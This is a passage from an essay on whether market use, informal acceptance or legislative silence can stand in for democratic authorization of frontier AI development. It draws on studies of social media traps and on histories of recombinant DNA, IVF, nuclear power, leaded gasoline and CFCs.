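The 2013 respondents wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer, although Starr had treated driving as something close to a national verdict that its risks were acceptable. The exact figure deserves little weight, since the same people wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer. Both samples were also small, and the first came from a liberal, environmentally minded group that may have been harder to satisfy than most Americans. Still, it is reasonable to drive to work every day and want the law to make driving safer.

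### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised an objection that better data would not answer. In *Risk and Consent* (1982), he questioned whether people's market choices can justify decisions that a central authority makes for everyone. People in a market choose among the options it offers, for their own purposes, and they may want public decisions to rest on other values. A woman who rides a motorcycle to work can consistently want strict safety rules for her daughter's school bus. A miner who takes a dangerous job for extra pay has not agreed that the state should value his neighbors' lives at the same rate. Anyone who treats an average of such choices as the public's view may be attributing to people an opinion they don't hold.

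Wong makes much the same complaint about implied consent. MacLean's objection is much more serious when people's purchases take the place of a regulator's decision than when market evidence only informs it. Regulators use such evidence all the time. American agencies, for example, estimate what it is worth to reduce a risk of death partly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. This seems reasonable, since without some common figure an agency might spend a fortune to prevent one death and nothing to prevent another. An agency that uses the wage data still has to make a decision that people can read and challenge in court.

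### When everyone buys and everyone would vote to stop

Buying a product can also differ from accepting its consequences because each person can gain from using it while everyone's use leaves them all worse off. Suppose each of 1,000 people can use a product that gives its user a benefit of 5 and does 0.01 of harm to every member of the group, including the user. Using it leaves any individual 5 − 0.01 = 4.99 better off, whatever the others do, so all of them use it. Each then suffers the harm from 1,000 people's use, which is 10, and ends up with 5 − 10 = −5, compared with 0 if nobody used it. They would therefore all vote to stop, even though none of them made a mistake in buying it.

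If *n* people use the product, a user ends up with 5 − 0.01*n* and a non-user with −0.01*n*. With 100 users, each user gains 4 and the other 900 people lose 1 each. Once there are more than 500 users, even the users are worse off than if the product had never existed. They still have no reason to quit, because quitting means giving up 5 to avoid a loss of only 0.01. Every new user, including the first, lowers the group's total by 5.

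Now suppose that each person's use causes every member a loss of 0.004 instead of 0.01. Using the product is worth 4.996 to an individual, so everyone still buys it. But universal use now leaves each of them with 5 − 4 = 1, and they would all vote to keep it. Sales are the same in both cases, so an observer who knows only that everyone bought the product can't tell whether the group would vote to keep it or get rid of it.

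People differ, and some would gain enough to vote for the product despite the greater harm. The example also treats the harm as certain. For a risk, the 0.01 would be one user's contribution to the chance of a disaster, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. When a company has many millions of customers, one more subscription adds almost nothing to the danger, so a sensible person can ignore that addition when she decides whether to subscribe. Her subscription therefore doesn't show whether she finds the total danger acceptable.

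*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI use with a similar structure. AI systems can lose accuracy and variety when developers train them on the output of earlier systems. In the mathematical model, people collaborate in pairs and share the benefit of what they produce. It is rational for individuals to adopt AI, but doing so feeds more AI-generated material back into training and, without intervention, lowers collective welfare. The result is theoretical, and the harm is worse knowledge and culture, which is far less severe than catastrophe.

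### TikTok and Instagram

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for a trap of this kind among more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), which they later described for policymakers in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it to anyone who had asked for that much or less.

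Users wanted to be paid an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. About 90 percent put a positive value on access. From these figures alone, an economist would conclude that both products made their users better off.

Next, the researchers told the students that other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate. The payment the students wanted for deactivating fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, as one would expect if an app is less useful with fewer friends on it.

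Finally, the researchers asked about a deactivation that covered all the participating students at the university, including the respondent. The average TikTok user was now willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Students who did not use the platforms were even keener, and 83 percent of those not on TikTok would have paid something. For comparison, the researchers also asked about a maps app, and only 5 percent of respondents said they would prefer a world without it.

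Among users who wished that a platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok. Social media differs here from the product in the worked example, which harms users and non-users equally and is worth 4.99 to an individual however many others have it. Each new Instagram user makes staying away a little worse, which pushes more people to join. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can therefore increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. TikTok, for instance, hides the comments on its videos from people without accounts.

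Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Only 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, so most would not have paid to switch it off. For TikTok the figure was 60 percent, but only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it when the researchers asked them directly. Perhaps a four-week break with everyone on campus appeals to people who wouldn't want to abolish the app. College students may also worry more than older adults about missing out, and some of the researchers have an interest in the result because they founded a company that organizes collective breaks from social media. The researchers don't recommend a general ban for adults.

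Many of the students wanted to be paid to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Their use of the app was therefore poor evidence that they were glad it existed, though it would be a mistake to say they had voted against it.

*Parents trapped between circuits*, an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study that is the nearest parallel for AI. Parents said how much they would pay for a teenager's AI subscription if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of teenagers in their region used AI, and they would pay more when more teenagers used it. This could be because they distrusted AI but didn't want their children to fall behind, or because they took its popularity as a sign that it was useful. The amount they would pay for no teenager to have AI would be a better guide to their view of it.

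### Is using a chatbot consent?

The case for treating chatbot use as consent is stronger than the slogan about voting with one's wallet suggests. People have heard warnings about AI, including some from the companies that make it. Most could do without a chatbot, yet many use one every day. Some pay for it, and they could easily find out that the company spends the money on building more powerful models. These paying users have done more than stay silent about the risks, because they have helped fund the activity that creates them.

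Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, replied to this kind of argument in 2024 that wanting useful tools is different from wanting superhuman AI. A man who asks ChatGPT to improve his cover letter wants a better cover letter, and he may be horrified by the idea of a machine that outthinks everyone on Earth. But companies use the income from these tools to develop superhuman AI, so he can't pay for the tool without contributing to the larger project. His contribution is tiny, however, and the company would carry on without it. His subscription shows only that he would rather have the chatbot than the $20 or so a month it costs him.

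A market could separate demand for a chatbot from support for building superhuman AI if one company sold a good chatbot and promised never to build anything much more capable, while its rival sold an equally good one and promised superhuman AI as soon as possible. If customers chose the rival in large numbers, Samuel's reply would be weaker. In practice, a customer who picks the more ambitious company may just be picking the better chatbot.

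The argument about funding has some force, because a customer who knows what her subscription pays for may share some responsibility for it, as a small investor would. But her payment doesn't entitle her to permit a danger to other people. About half of American adults never use chatbots, and most of those have no plans to, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Sustained use is still good evidence that people benefit from a product. Someone who keeps using a chatbot after the novelty has worn off has tried it on her own problems, and she usually knows better than a critic whether it helps. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) also supports this. The experiment with college students doesn't show that every popular product is a trap, because hardly any of the students wanted to be rid of their maps.

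Behavior also has an advantage over opinion because it involves giving something up. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42 percent of British adults said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. They gave up nothing by saying so, and some of them may use it every day. Defenders of AI could reasonably suspect that these respondents don't quite mean it. But the respondents may instead be in the same position as the students on TikTok, and the poll doesn't show which explanation is right.

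A legislature deciding whether to permit frontier AI development would want to know how much people use today's models and what they get from them, because restrictions could take away something valuable. It would learn less from this about future models, since nobody has tried them yet.

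## Did earlier technologies become legitimate without a vote?

Americans never held a national vote on whether to have cars, electricity or the internet. Companies built these things, customers paid for them, and most of the regulation came later. Congress did not call for federal safety standards for cars until 1966, when Americans had been driving for about seventy years and crashes were killing around 50,000 people a year. Hardly anyone now thinks cars are illegitimate because the public never voted on them. People who defend AI development on these grounds say it is following the usual course, and that its critics want a vote they never wanted for cars or phones.

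Defenders of informal acceptance can add that an early vote would have had little value. A legislature in 1900 would have known cars as noisy machines that belonged to the rich and frightened horses. It could not have foreseen suburbs or smog. By 1966, lawmakers knew how people died in crashes, and regulators could require seat belts and steering columns that collapsed instead of impaling the driver. If people learn what a technology does by living with it, their later approval is better informed than any permission they could have given at the start.

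### How people stop asking

The sociologist Mark Suchman explained how approval of this kind can develop without a decision. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a family in 1910 supports the power company because it wants electric light. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that what the company does is right. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people finding an arrangement understandable and, eventually, taking it for granted. The family's grandchildren don't actively approve of electricity, because it doesn't occur to them that there is anything to approve. Suchman thought that taking something for granted was the most powerful source of legitimacy, since people don't challenge an arrangement when they can't imagine an alternative.

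This seems a fair account of what happened with cars and electricity. But Suchman was studying descriptive legitimacy. He pointed out that an organization can depart far from its society's standards and keep its legitimacy if nobody notices, as the Canadian pulp mill did before anyone knew about the dioxin.

AI is only partway through this process. Many people find chatbots useful, but the local votes against data centers suggest that the public does not yet take the technology for granted.

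Public bodies also made more decisions about early cars, electricity and the internet than the argument suggests. Until 1896, British law limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads, and Parliament had to change it before cars were practical. Thomas Edison needed a franchise from New York's aldermen before he could dig up the streets for his cables. In 1923 Cincinnati voters rejected a proposal to fit every car in the city with a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. The internet grew out of networks that the American government paid for, and one of them barred most commercial traffic until the early 1990s. None of these was a decision on whether to have the technology at all, so they don't refute the historical argument, but they show that public bodies could often refuse something important.

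### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is a better test than cars or electricity, which never threatened to kill everyone. The scientists who developed it feared that it might start an epidemic. Congress never passed a law to authorize it, and it is now an ordinary laboratory technique.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms. They often grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter to the journal Science, eleven scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories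 acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". No law required anyone to comply, but scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the meeting; Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon afterwards. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, decided the final guest list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation,"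 but the conference did not formally discuss it. On the last morning the scientists agreed that work should go on with safeguards and that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. The next day an NIH committee adopted it as the interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Up to this point the process was largely informal, and Senator Edward Kennedy objected to it for that reason. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) recounts his complaint that the scientists were making public policy and that "they were making it in private." But the episode is an awkward precedent for the view that informal acceptance can replace democratic authorization, because the scientists stopped voluntarily, before any accident, and didn't treat the public's silence as permission to continue.

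### Money and a city's vote

The rules became more formal in June 1976, when NIH issued detailed guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set precautions for others. The guidelines were stricter than what the scientists had agreed at Asilomar. NIH (1976) announced that they would govern its own laboratories and those of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. It had discussed drafts at public meetings, with advisers on law, ethics and consumer affairs. Spivak and colleagues report that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, still thought the four months between the first discussions and the final guidelines had given the public too little time.

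The guidelines were not law, but a scientist who broke them could lose her funding. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they paid for. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, also describes a 1981 proposal by two biologists, one of whom had signed the 1974 letter, to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code of good practice with no penalties. By then most people in the field thought the early fears had been exaggerated, and NIH had relaxed the rules several times. Its advisory committee nevertheless voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines are still a condition of that funding, and NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a broader policy that would also cover natural disease agents.

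NIH's regulation of recombinant DNA research is an intermediate case under the definition of democratic authorization. NIH decided in advance which experiments its scientists could do, could revise those decisions, and answered indirectly to elected officials. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in having the agency that funded most of the research also regulate it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. This is a reasonable objection to NIH as a judge, but it is hard to say that no public decision was made.

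Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. In February 1976 Harvard advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classifieds about its plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. The city manager saw no need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue. Some of Harvard's own biologists then objected to the laboratory, a Boston newspaper ran a cover story in June headed "Biohazards at Harvard," and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings (Scheffler, *Asilomar Goes Underground*, 2025). The audiences overflowed, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976).

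In March 1976 the people of Cambridge were silent about the laboratory because they had not heard about it, though an observer could easily have mistaken their silence for acceptance. Four months later they crowded into a council chamber to argue about it.

The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to examine the risks. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It then unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The council rejected Vellucci's attempt to ban the research, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and on February 7, 1977, it passed an ordinance 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule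 Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 a day, allowed the health commissioner to close a laboratory that broke the rules, and banned the most hazardous class of experiments. It applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded the work.

This is a very clear case of democratic authorization. A body that voters could remove considered a specific activity, heard from both sides, and permitted it with conditions. It decided within eight months, and the residents on the board were evidently able to follow the science.

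### The bills that failed

Congress did not follow with a law. Spivak and colleagues count 14 different bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. One in each chamber got through full committee, but neither reached the floor. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the Senate bill was unlikely to pass without an override clause, which Kennedy opposed. Meanwhile, the research looked safer and more useful than it had in 1974. By 1978 scientists had used it to make human insulin.

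Private companies therefore did much of their early work without federal authorization. Johnson says that most followed the guidelines voluntarily. This part of the history supports the permissive thesis best.

Some companies in California moved to towns that they expected to leave them alone. In the Boston area, Scheffler found, companies came to prefer places with rules. The Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge but had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the aldermen refused a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It had more trouble with neighbors in Boston and eventually moved to Cambridge. Biogen, another early company, chose Cambridge partly because the city had already debated the issue. It also helped revive the city's ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed in 1978. Biogen accepted inspections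 and fees but resisted a yearly permit review, because it did not want to risk millions of dollars on a permit that the city might withdraw.

When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. By then Cambridge had a permit process and an inspection system and had refused some things, so the residents' silence was stronger evidence of acceptance than the silence of February 1976. They may also have wanted the jobs and tax revenue. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in Cambridge. By 2024, around 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

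Scheffler argues that binding local rules helped the industry to grow. The industry also did well in the more lenient parts of California, so it probably could have grown without them. But at least in greater Boston, public acceptance largely followed formal permission and did not replace it.

The most catastrophic use of the technique, making biological weapons, was also never left to informal acceptance. In 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to make such weapons, but decided it did not need to because an international convention already prohibited them. That convention came into force in March 1975, one month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

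### IVF with and without a statute

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, gives the permissive thesis better support. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused on ethical grounds to fund the scientists developing it. They went ahead anyway, though no British law had authorized the procedure, and Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born in July 1978.

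In 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth, Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which followed a 1984 report by a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Act made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a license, and it set a limit of 14 days on growing embryos for research. By then thousands of British families had children conceived by IVF, and members of Parliament could hardly have voted as if they were still deciding whether to allow it.

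The United States never passed a comparable law. Spivak and colleagues found 32 bills between 1977 and 1982 that mentioned IVF or something like it, but 30 were really about abortion. A federal ethics board had to approve any IVF research that used federal money. The government let the board lapse around 1980 but kept the requirement, so for more than a decade nobody could get approval. This gave opponents of embryo research what they wanted without a law. Private clinics carried on without federal money. In 1992 Congress required them to report their success rates, mainly to protect customers.

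IVF is now a familiar way to have a baby in both Britain and the United States, so people evidently did not need a statute to accept it. Critics of informal acceptance should concede this. The British law did more to settle what scientists could do with embryos, a question patients had never decided by using the clinics. The American approach also left clinics exposed to legal risk. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. The legislature gave them legal protection within three weeks.

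Still, IVF was well suited to informal acceptance. The medical risks fell mostly on women who had asked for the treatment and on the children they hoped to have. If the first children had been seriously ill, doctors would have seen it and could have stopped.

### A technology that needed a law first

Civil nuclear power spread only after the law allowed it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the American government owned all the material that could fuel a reactor, and private companies could not lawfully run one. In 1954, Congress allowed companies to build reactors under federal license. Later, some countries also put individual plants to a vote, as Austria did by referendum and Finland did in its parliament.

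Even with a license, companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage from an accident, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst case could cause $7 billion in property damage and kill 3,400 people. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and freed the companies from liability for anything above the total. It took a vote in Congress to shift the risk that private insurers wouldn't cover onto taxpayers and people living near the plants, who might not get full compensation.

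Nuclear power is an unusual case because the government had invented the technology as a weapon, in secret, and wanted to keep control of it, so public safety was not Congress's only reason for requiring licenses. The liability cap is also a reason not to treat authorization as a guarantee of safety. Still, nuclear power shows that society sometimes requires permission first. Legislators thought the technology dangerous enough to require it, and the first commercial plants still opened within a few years.

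### Leaded gasoline and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, was largely responsible for two of the most widely accepted and harmful products of the twentieth century. In 1921 he found that adding a lead compound to gasoline stopped engines from knocking. In the late 1920s he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and later in spray cans.

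Several places banned leaded gasoline after five workers died in 1924 at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. The maker suspended sales, and the federal government appointed a committee of experts, which reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but that research should continue. Sales resumed, and most drivers thought no more about it for the next forty years. No one could smell the lead in the exhaust. It damaged children's brains, but the effect on any one child was too small for a parent to detect. After the United States began reducing lead in gasoline in the 1970s, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third in four years. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

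Drivers accepted leaded gasoline as completely as they accepted cars. It was useful, respectable people sold it, and it became part of ordinary life, much as Suchman's account would predict. The process he describes led people to accept a fuel that was poisoning children just as it led them to accept electricity, so that process can't be what makes a technology rightful.

Before the evidence came in, it was probably reasonable for most drivers to accept lead in fuel. It was less reasonable for the companies, since doctors and scientists had warned in 1925 that lead from exhausts would build up in people's bodies. And the drivers' acceptance, even if reasonable, was not consent on behalf of the children who breathed the fumes.

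CFCs were a more innocent mistake, because they were safe to be near and replaced refrigerants that sometimes leaked and killed people in their homes. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans before the government banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. Customers acted faster than regulators once they knew about the danger, which counts in favor of informal pressure.

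But their boycott did little to reduce the use of CFCs in refrigerators or in other countries. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century, and somewhat later over Antarctica. People had accepted CFCs for more than forty years before anyone knew that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

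### When later acceptance works

These cases suggest that waiting to see whether people accept a technology works best when its harm is local or gradual. Cars killed a great many people, but only a few at a time, so the country could keep passing laws in response. An epidemic from a laboratory might have come all at once and spread everywhere, so Berg and his colleagues did not wait for the public's reaction.

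Gradual harm gives people a chance to object only if they can see it. A car crash leaves a wreck and a police report, and by the 1960s officials could count the deaths and look for their causes. The harm from lead was even more gradual, which made it worse, because nobody had a reason to object in any single year. Only chemists could see the harm from CFCs. Where ordinary people can't notice a harm, their acceptance depends on experts looking for it and being free to publish what they find.

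Informal acceptance also depends on someone being able to object afterwards, and after extinction nobody could. Crash victims could sue, and their families could campaign. The children with lead in their blood could not complain for themselves, and their parents did not know about the harm.

Finally, people need to be able to withdraw their acceptance. This was fairly easy with spray cans, which had substitutes, and much harder with cars. By the time Americans knew what cars did to cities, many lived where they could not buy groceries without one. A government could still make cars safer but could hardly have abolished them. This weakens the argument that society does better to wait until it understands a technology before judging it. People learn by living with a technology, but they also come to depend on it, and some of what later looks like informed approval may be dependence.

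Recombinant DNA research is sometimes cited as a technology that earned acceptance by meeting these conditions. It met them partly because of the safety rules for the research. Containment kept possible accidents small, the guidelines required laboratories to watch for accidents, and NIH started with the safer experiments and relaxed its requirements as evidence accumulated.

### What the list of successes leaves out

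People who argue that earlier technologies became legitimate without a vote nearly always cite cars, electricity and the internet. They do not mention leaded gasoline, asbestos insulation, or the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to check the fit of children's shoes, though these also spread without a vote. Anyone who looks only at technologies that people still accept will conclude that the ones adopted without a vote turned out to be acceptable. A fair test would include every technology that spread this way and count how many we would now approve.

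The bias is more serious when the danger is extinction, because nobody would be left to list a technology that had killed everyone. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that major new technologies carry no chance of killing everyone or that each carries a 5 percent chance. Humanity then survives ten of them. If each carried a 5 percent chance, the probability of surviving all ten was 0.95^10, or about 0.6. If there was no danger, it was 1. By the ordinary rules of probability, her confidence in the safe hypothesis should rise only from 50 percent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or about 63 percent.

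Even that may be too generous. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people will always look back on a history without extinction, however dangerous it was, and so are likely to underestimate the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether and how to correct for this, but the first calculation does not depend on the answer. A good record with ten earlier technologies is weak evidence against a danger of a few percent in the next one, and weaker still if the next one is unlike the others.

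Fredrickson thought that anyone judging the Asilomar conference should ignore the fact that none of the feared hazards had appeared, because the scientists could not have known in 1975 that none would. The same rule should apply to technologies that spread with much less care. If a company exposes people to a serious risk and nothing happens, their luck does not show that the company was entitled to take the risk.

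How a technology came to be accepted is also different from what makes it legitimate now. Electricity spread because people wanted it. If it is legitimate today, this may be because it does far more good than harm, or because legislatures and utility commissions have spent a century deciding what power companies may do. The first explanation doesn't depend on whether there was a vote, and under the second, legitimacy comes from public decisions.

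People sometimes ratify what others have done for them, but later acceptance may not make up for the lack of earlier permission. A patient who wakes up to find that a surgeon has removed a tumor without asking may be glad of it and still have been wronged. At most, she can forgive him for an operation that is already over. Most people seem to have forgiven the makers of cars in this way, though the people killed by cars are not among them.

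## Are legislatures too slow, and does their silence amount to permission?

Someone may agree that a vote beforehand is better than forgiveness afterwards and still think AI develops too fast for a vote. A legislature needs months or years to understand a technology, draft a law and pass it. By then developers have released several new models, and the law covers systems few people still use. On this view, if authorization always comes too late, developers should proceed and treat the reactions of users and critics as a substitute in the meantime.

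### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that supports part of this argument. Early in a technology's development, a society can still change course easily, but it doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later, people can see the harm, but companies have built factories and customers have come to depend on the product. By then, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

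The argument from speed relies on the first half of the dilemma. If early rules are guesswork, waiting seems sensible. But the second half is a reason to act early, because a government that waits for evidence may no longer be able to do much when the evidence arrives.

Collingridge himself advised society to prefer decisions it can correct. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted to keep several technical options open, favor those with low fixed costs, choose technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, and avoid decisions that can't be taken in small steps. He also thought competition made correction harder, because rivals put their effort into improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives. By these standards, a chatbot that gives bad cooking advice is fairly safe to release early, since the company can soon fix it, while an activity that might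 kill everyone is about the worst candidate, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, tested the dilemma against later experience in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and found it too pessimistic. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards, which he counts as a success only if the environment doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Reactors and airliners were too complex for engineers to work out every way they might fail, but there were not many reactors, and competent organizations ran them, so regulators could insist on several layers of protection. A government can therefore control a danger it doesn't fully understand if it knows where to put the controls.

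Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centers to do it. But Parson lists AI among the technologies so loosely defined that a rule can easily miss the dangerous part. And once a model is finished, people use it for thousands of purposes.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge seems doubtful for AI. Nobody in 1930 suspected that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, whereas AI developers have themselves warned of extinction, though nobody knows how likely it is.

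Some of the public's ignorance is also avoidable. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence might help other developers. That may justify keeping it from competitors, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a legislature, which could require companies to show it to officials in confidence.

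### How slow is the law?

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observes that people often say the law lags behind technology. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives one of the fullest recent explanations of why. To make a rule, an American agency has to produce analyses, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits, so its lawyers end up drafting for a judge who might one day review it. By the time the rule arrives, he writes, the process "assumes a world that no longer exists."

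Many specialists share his pessimism about speed, if not his politics. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy. Most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' ability to regulate it over the next decade, and considered this very undesirable. One objected that the lag was "an old argument and not universally true," because regulation sets out values that new technologies have to meet. According to The Living Library's *Runaway Technology*, the legal scholar Joshua Fairfield goes further, arguing that law can keep up because it is a technology that people built and can improve.

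Amodei made a version of this argument in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him who should decide the principles in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Amodei described three "loops" in which Anthropic revises its own document, companies publish theirs and borrow from one another, and the wider society contributes, as in the exercise with about 1,000 Americans. He then raised what he called a crazy idea, "systems of representative government having input." But he said, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow," and added that this was exactly why people should be careful about legislation and AI regulation. He could imagine a law requiring every company's constitution to begin with the same section, but thought it would be too rigid.

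Amodei's remark was about the wording of a document that Anthropic often revises, and he was not arguing against all AI law. Earlier in the interview he had criticized a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them, because at the current pace "10 years is an eternity." He admitted that legislatures are "normally not nimble" but said he was writing essays to make policymakers hurry. He wanted them to act very fast if evidence of a serious danger, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, appeared.

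Lovely replies that Amodei treats representative democracy as a pleasant extra to be added over several years. In September 2026 Amodei told CBS that joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years," but he has also written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. Lovely seems right about the timing, because if both of Amodei's estimates are correct, joint oversight will come after the companies have made the most important decisions.

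Legislatures can act quickly when they want to. British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020, and it became law six days later. The United States tested the first atomic bomb, Trinity, on July 16, 1945, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act just over a year later, on August 1, 1946. The European Union took much longer over its AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it came into force in August 2024, and the Commission could start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

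These durations are hard to compare. The United States had already destroyed two cities with atomic bombs before Congress began work on its law. The last two years of the European timetable were mostly a grace period that lawmakers chose to give companies. The House of Commons passed the Coronavirus Bill, more than 300 pages long, in a single day, so its members can hardly have studied it closely. Still, the range from six days to five years suggests that how fast legislators act depends a good deal on how urgent they think a matter is.

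AI is improving quickly even compared with the pace at which the faster laws were passed. METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

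At that rate, the length would grow about elevenfold in the 12.5 months between the Trinity test and the Atomic Energy Act (12.5 ÷ 3.6 is about 3.5 doublings). It would grow by about 4 percent during the six days of the Coronavirus Bill, and more than 100,000-fold over the European Union's 63 months. A law that described today's models in detail would clearly not last 63 months, although the last figure is not a forecast.

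The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, though the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress may even be speeding up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's Anthropic assessment found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The danger from AI may therefore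 grow faster or slower than its skill at programming.

A law also doesn't have to change every time the models do. Legislatures did not rewrite the requirement to hold a driver's license whenever a faster car came out. A law saying that nobody may train the most capable models without approval would still apply when the next model appeared, although an agency might have to keep adjusting the definition of "most capable." The objection that legislatures are too slow is much stronger against detailed technical rules than against a decision about who may build these systems and on what conditions.

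### Permission as the default

Suppose a legislature needs two years to decide whether companies may train models beyond some level of capability. During those two years, companies can train such models if the law allows it by default, but must wait if the law requires a license. The legislature is equally slow in both cases, so we can't use its slowness to decide whether the companies should go ahead. The argument from speed works only if permission is the right default, which is the point in dispute.

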